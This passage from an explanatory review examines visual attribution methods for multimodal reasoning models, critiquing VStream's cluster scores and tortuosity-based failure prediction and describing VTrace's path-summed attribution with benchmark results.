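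The higher correlation for DINOv3's clusters may only mean that their effects are easier to predict, since each partition has its own list of true effects. It doesn't show that the clusters are closer to the units the model uses, and the SigLIP result is evidence against that interpretation. SigLIP's features gave lower scores even though they are probably more like the ones Qwen3-VL uses, because Qwen3-VL's vision transformer started from SigLIP-2, a later version of SigLIP. Tidy object boundaries seem to help the estimator whether or not the explained model has them.

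The comparisons also don't show whether the explanation stays the same. Two partitions can both score 0.70 and still attribute a reasoning step to different parts of the image, as with the beak-and-water and mixed groupings in the six-token example. A direct test would spread each cluster's score over its pixels and compare the resulting maps for one reasoning step under DINOv3, CLIP and k-means. The test should also vary the stopping distance, which Kang and colleagues found to be the most sensitive setting. Below 0.3 the clusters became small and the scores noisy, and above 0.7 different objects merged.

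Kang and colleagues report that R² varied by about 0.01 across three seeds. This shows that accuracy is stable on average, but the scores of individual clusters could still change. The clustering has no random start, so any differences between runs on the same image and text would come from the trained weights. They did not test small changes to the image, which could alter both the clusters and the text. At the time of the announcement, their code page listed the implementation as still being packaged for release, so other groups would have had to rebuild the method to run these checks.

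### The written words and the reasoning behind them

The ICML conference's plain-language summary of *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* presents the method as a way to check whether a reasoning step is based on the right part of the image or merely sounds plausible. VStream can partly do this. If the model writes about a flat bill and blocking the beak doesn't affect those words, they probably came from elsewhere, such as earlier text or general knowledge about ducks.

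The opposite result is harder to interpret. Suppose a model answers "duck" whenever it detects water, but has learned to justify its answers by describing the animal. Blocking the beak would make the words "flat bill" much less probable, so VStream would correctly mark the beak for that step. That explanation would be causally faithful for the words but misleading about the decision, because the answer would still depend on the water.

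To catch this, an analyst could block the beak before the model writes anything, let it write a new chain of reasoning, and see whether the answer changes. Repeating this for the water would identify the cause in the example. If the model chooses its words at random, the analyst may need to repeat the test many times, and VStream was built to avoid this kind of extra computation. The analyst could also compute a VStream score for the final answer while leaving the original reasoning in place, but this would miss whatever the image contributed through earlier steps.

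A low score can also be correct. Once the model has written an equation, solving it requires no more information from the image, so weak visual attribution is normal during algebra. Kang and colleagues recommend interpreting low scores at those steps this way. However, attribution would be just as weak if the model had copied a wrong number from the image three steps earlier, so the user has to check the earlier step too.

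### Less steady attributions when reasoning fails

VStream produces one list of scores per step, so one can follow how the model's use of the image changes. Kang and colleagues keep the top 32 scores of each step and use PCA to reduce them to three numbers, so a chain of reasoning becomes a path through three-dimensional space. Tortuosity is the length of this path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. On Qwen3-VL, tortuosity averaged 13.7 for 1,500 successful chains and 25.4 for 1,500 failed ones. The other three models showed similar gaps.

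VStream interprets its results to mean that successful chains settle early on a consistent set of regions, while failed ones keep switching. At least two other explanations are possible.

One possible explanation for the gap in tortuosity between successes and failures is the length of the text. If the scores at each step were a fixed list plus random noise, the first and last steps would be about as far apart as any two neighbouring steps, and tortuosity would roughly equal the number of moves. Chains with 14 and 25 moves would then produce values close to the real ones, even if the model used the image equally steadily in both. The path lengths fit this explanation, averaging 0.003 for successes and 0.006 for failures, so dividing by tortuosity gives almost the same distance between start and end in both groups. Failed chains may well be longer, since harder questions tend to need more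 steps, and lengths vary widely, clustering around 400 and 3,200 text tokens in the training data. Comparing successes and failures with the same number of steps would show how much of the gap remains.

Alternatively, the estimator may be less reliable on failed chains, since its training examples include only questions that the model answered correctly. Kang and colleagues found that R² starts to fall about 20% of the way through incorrect chains but stays steady in correct ones. They treat the fall as a further warning sign, but it also means that part of the wandering could be prediction error. Recomputing the paths for a few hundred chains from real ablation effects would distinguish real wandering from prediction error. The fall in R² is also impractical as a live warning, because computing R² requires the real effects, and measuring those requires the extra runs that VStream is meant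 to replace.

It is also unclear what the path measures. For example, the scores for beak, water and sky might change from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). If the software sorts the top scores from highest to lowest, the two steps look identical, even though the highest score has moved from the beak to the sky. If it keeps the clusters in a fixed order, the steps are 0.71 apart, but the entry for the beak in one image represents something unrelated in the next, and a PCA over many images would mix them.

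Kang and colleagues tested early prediction of failure on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present in a photograph. After 30% of the reasoning, tortuosity predicted failure with an AUC of 0.69, so a randomly chosen failed chain had higher tortuosity than a randomly chosen successful one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If tortuosity were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, and one chain in ten failed, an alarm that caught 44% of the failures would also go off for 20% of the successes, and about four out of five alarms would be false. A live system also can't identify the 30% point, because the length of the text is unknown until the reasoning ends.

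On the same questions, scores were more concentrated on a few clusters for errors about objects that weren't in the picture, and more spread out for other errors. Concentration averaged 0.228 for the first group, 0.196 for the second and 0.209 for successes, but the groups overlap heavily because each had a standard deviation above 0.05. In image captions, concentration was also linked to invented objects, with a rank correlation of 0.46. However, Kang and colleagues inspected individual examples and report the opposite pattern, that invented content often has diffuse scores. They suggest that diffuse attribution could be used to detect such content, but on POPE this detector would tend to miss errors about absent objects.

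In *TRAM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared correct and incorrect chains using another attribution method, FlashTrace, on smaller versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Total attribution to the image fell as the reasoning went on, but it did not consistently distinguish correct chains from incorrect ones, and on Qwen3-VL it was sometimes higher for incorrect chains. This doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, who measured how attribution moves rather than its total. Liu and colleagues did find that correct answers drew more on conclusions from the middle and later parts of the reasoning. If failures often come from not using such conclusions, scores for image clusters alone will not reveal the cause of those failures.

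### VTrace: following evidence through the written steps

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced VTrace, which accounts for the indirect effects that VStream leaves out. VTrace doesn't use clusters. It scores every image token and every word of the question, including what they contribute to the response through the words in between.

VTrace begins with a table $W$ of direct contributions. The entry $W_{ij}$ is large if token $j$ attends to token $i$ and the information it receives from $i$ points in the same direction as the change that attention makes to $j$. Unlike VStream's attention weights, $W$ takes the contents of token $i$ into account. To keep words from dominating the ranking, VTrace first subtracts the average contribution of all image tokens from the contribution of each image token, and does the same for the words of the question.

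It then adds up all paths from one token to another. After dividing the table by its largest entry to get $\hat W$, the total is

$$R = \hat W + \hat W^2 + \hat W^3 + \dots = (\mathbf{I} - \hat W)^{-1} - \mathbf{I},$$

where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because information only flows forward in the text. In the duck example, suppose the beak contributes 0.5 to the word "bill", "bill" contributes 0.8 to "duck", and the beak contributes only 0.05 to "duck" directly. The total from the beak to "duck" is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45, nine times the direct contribution.

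In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a police officer's cap was important evidence. It ranked 164th of 176 image tokens by direct contribution, 51st by its strongest single path and 2nd when VTrace added all paths. Across their data, the image's share of the credit for an answer rose from 0.7% to 8.5%.

In a final step, VTrace sets the balance between image and question. It masks the image alone, the question alone, and both together, and measures the drop in the response's log-probability each time. If the drops are 2, 3 and 6, the Shapley values are 2.5 for the image and 3.5 for the question, and VTrace rescales the image scores to match this ratio.

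The evaluation used deletion and insertion tests on six sets of visual reasoning questions. Yuan and colleagues let Qwen3-VL-8B write one response per question, then kept its words fixed and measured their probability as they blurred or restored parts of the image. These are the areas when only the image changes:

| Questions | Deletion, VTrace (low is better) | Deletion, best other | Insertion, VTrace (high is better) | Insertion, best other |
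|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.352 | 0.384 | 0.600 | 0.563 |
| MathVista | 0.311 | 0.354 | 0.662 | 0.600 |
| MMMU | 0.379 | 0.417 | 0.665 | 0.627 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.378 | 0.413 | 0.645 | 0.604 |
| MathVerse | 0.296 | 0.341 | 0.684 | 0.644 |
| VisualPuzzles | 0.309 | 0.324 | 0.557 | 0.531 |

VTrace is best in every row. On InternVL3.5-8B, it narrowly lost 2 of 12 such comparisons. Most of the gain comes from adding up the paths. Without this step, the average insertion area fell from 0.631 to 0.578. The tests use blurring, which has the usual weakness of leaving some information in place. Like VStream, they also keep the original words fixed, so a path through the word "bill" gets credit without any check on whether the model would have written "bill" without the beak.

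The path sum is also an approximation. The table averages contributions over all layers, so a path can combine information that reaches a word in layer 30 with information that leaves the same word in layer 5. That can't happen while the model processes a fixed text, because information from a late layer can reach an earlier one only through the choice of the next word. The table doesn't represent that choice separately.

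The results of VTrace and VStream aren't directly comparable. Yuan and colleagues compared VTrace with seven other methods but not VStream, and the two studies removed image information in different ways. Both studies included AttnLRP, which VTrace beat on every set of questions and VStream roughly matched, but they used different measures. VTrace needs a finished response and then takes a median of 0.26 seconds to attribute all of it. VStream takes 2.1 milliseconds per token, or about four seconds over 2,000 tokens, though it runs in the background and was timed on different hardware. VStream's main advantage is that a user can watch the scores as they appear and stop the model early.

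VTrace scores single tokens, so it does not require choosing a partition, but its maps are harder to read than a few named regions. An analyst could combine the two methods by summing VTrace's scores within each VStream cluster. Each cluster's score would then include its indirect contributions, and changing the partition would only regroup the same token scores.

Yuan and colleagues reported results for correct and incorrect answers separately. When only the image was changed, VTrace's deletion area was 0.333 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones, and the best competing method showed a similar gap (0.377 and 0.424). The insertion areas hardly differed. Image attributions may therefore be somewhat less accurate when the reasoning fails, even for methods that, unlike VStream, were not trained only on correct answers. Alternatively, the text of a wrong answer may depend less on any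 small part of the image.
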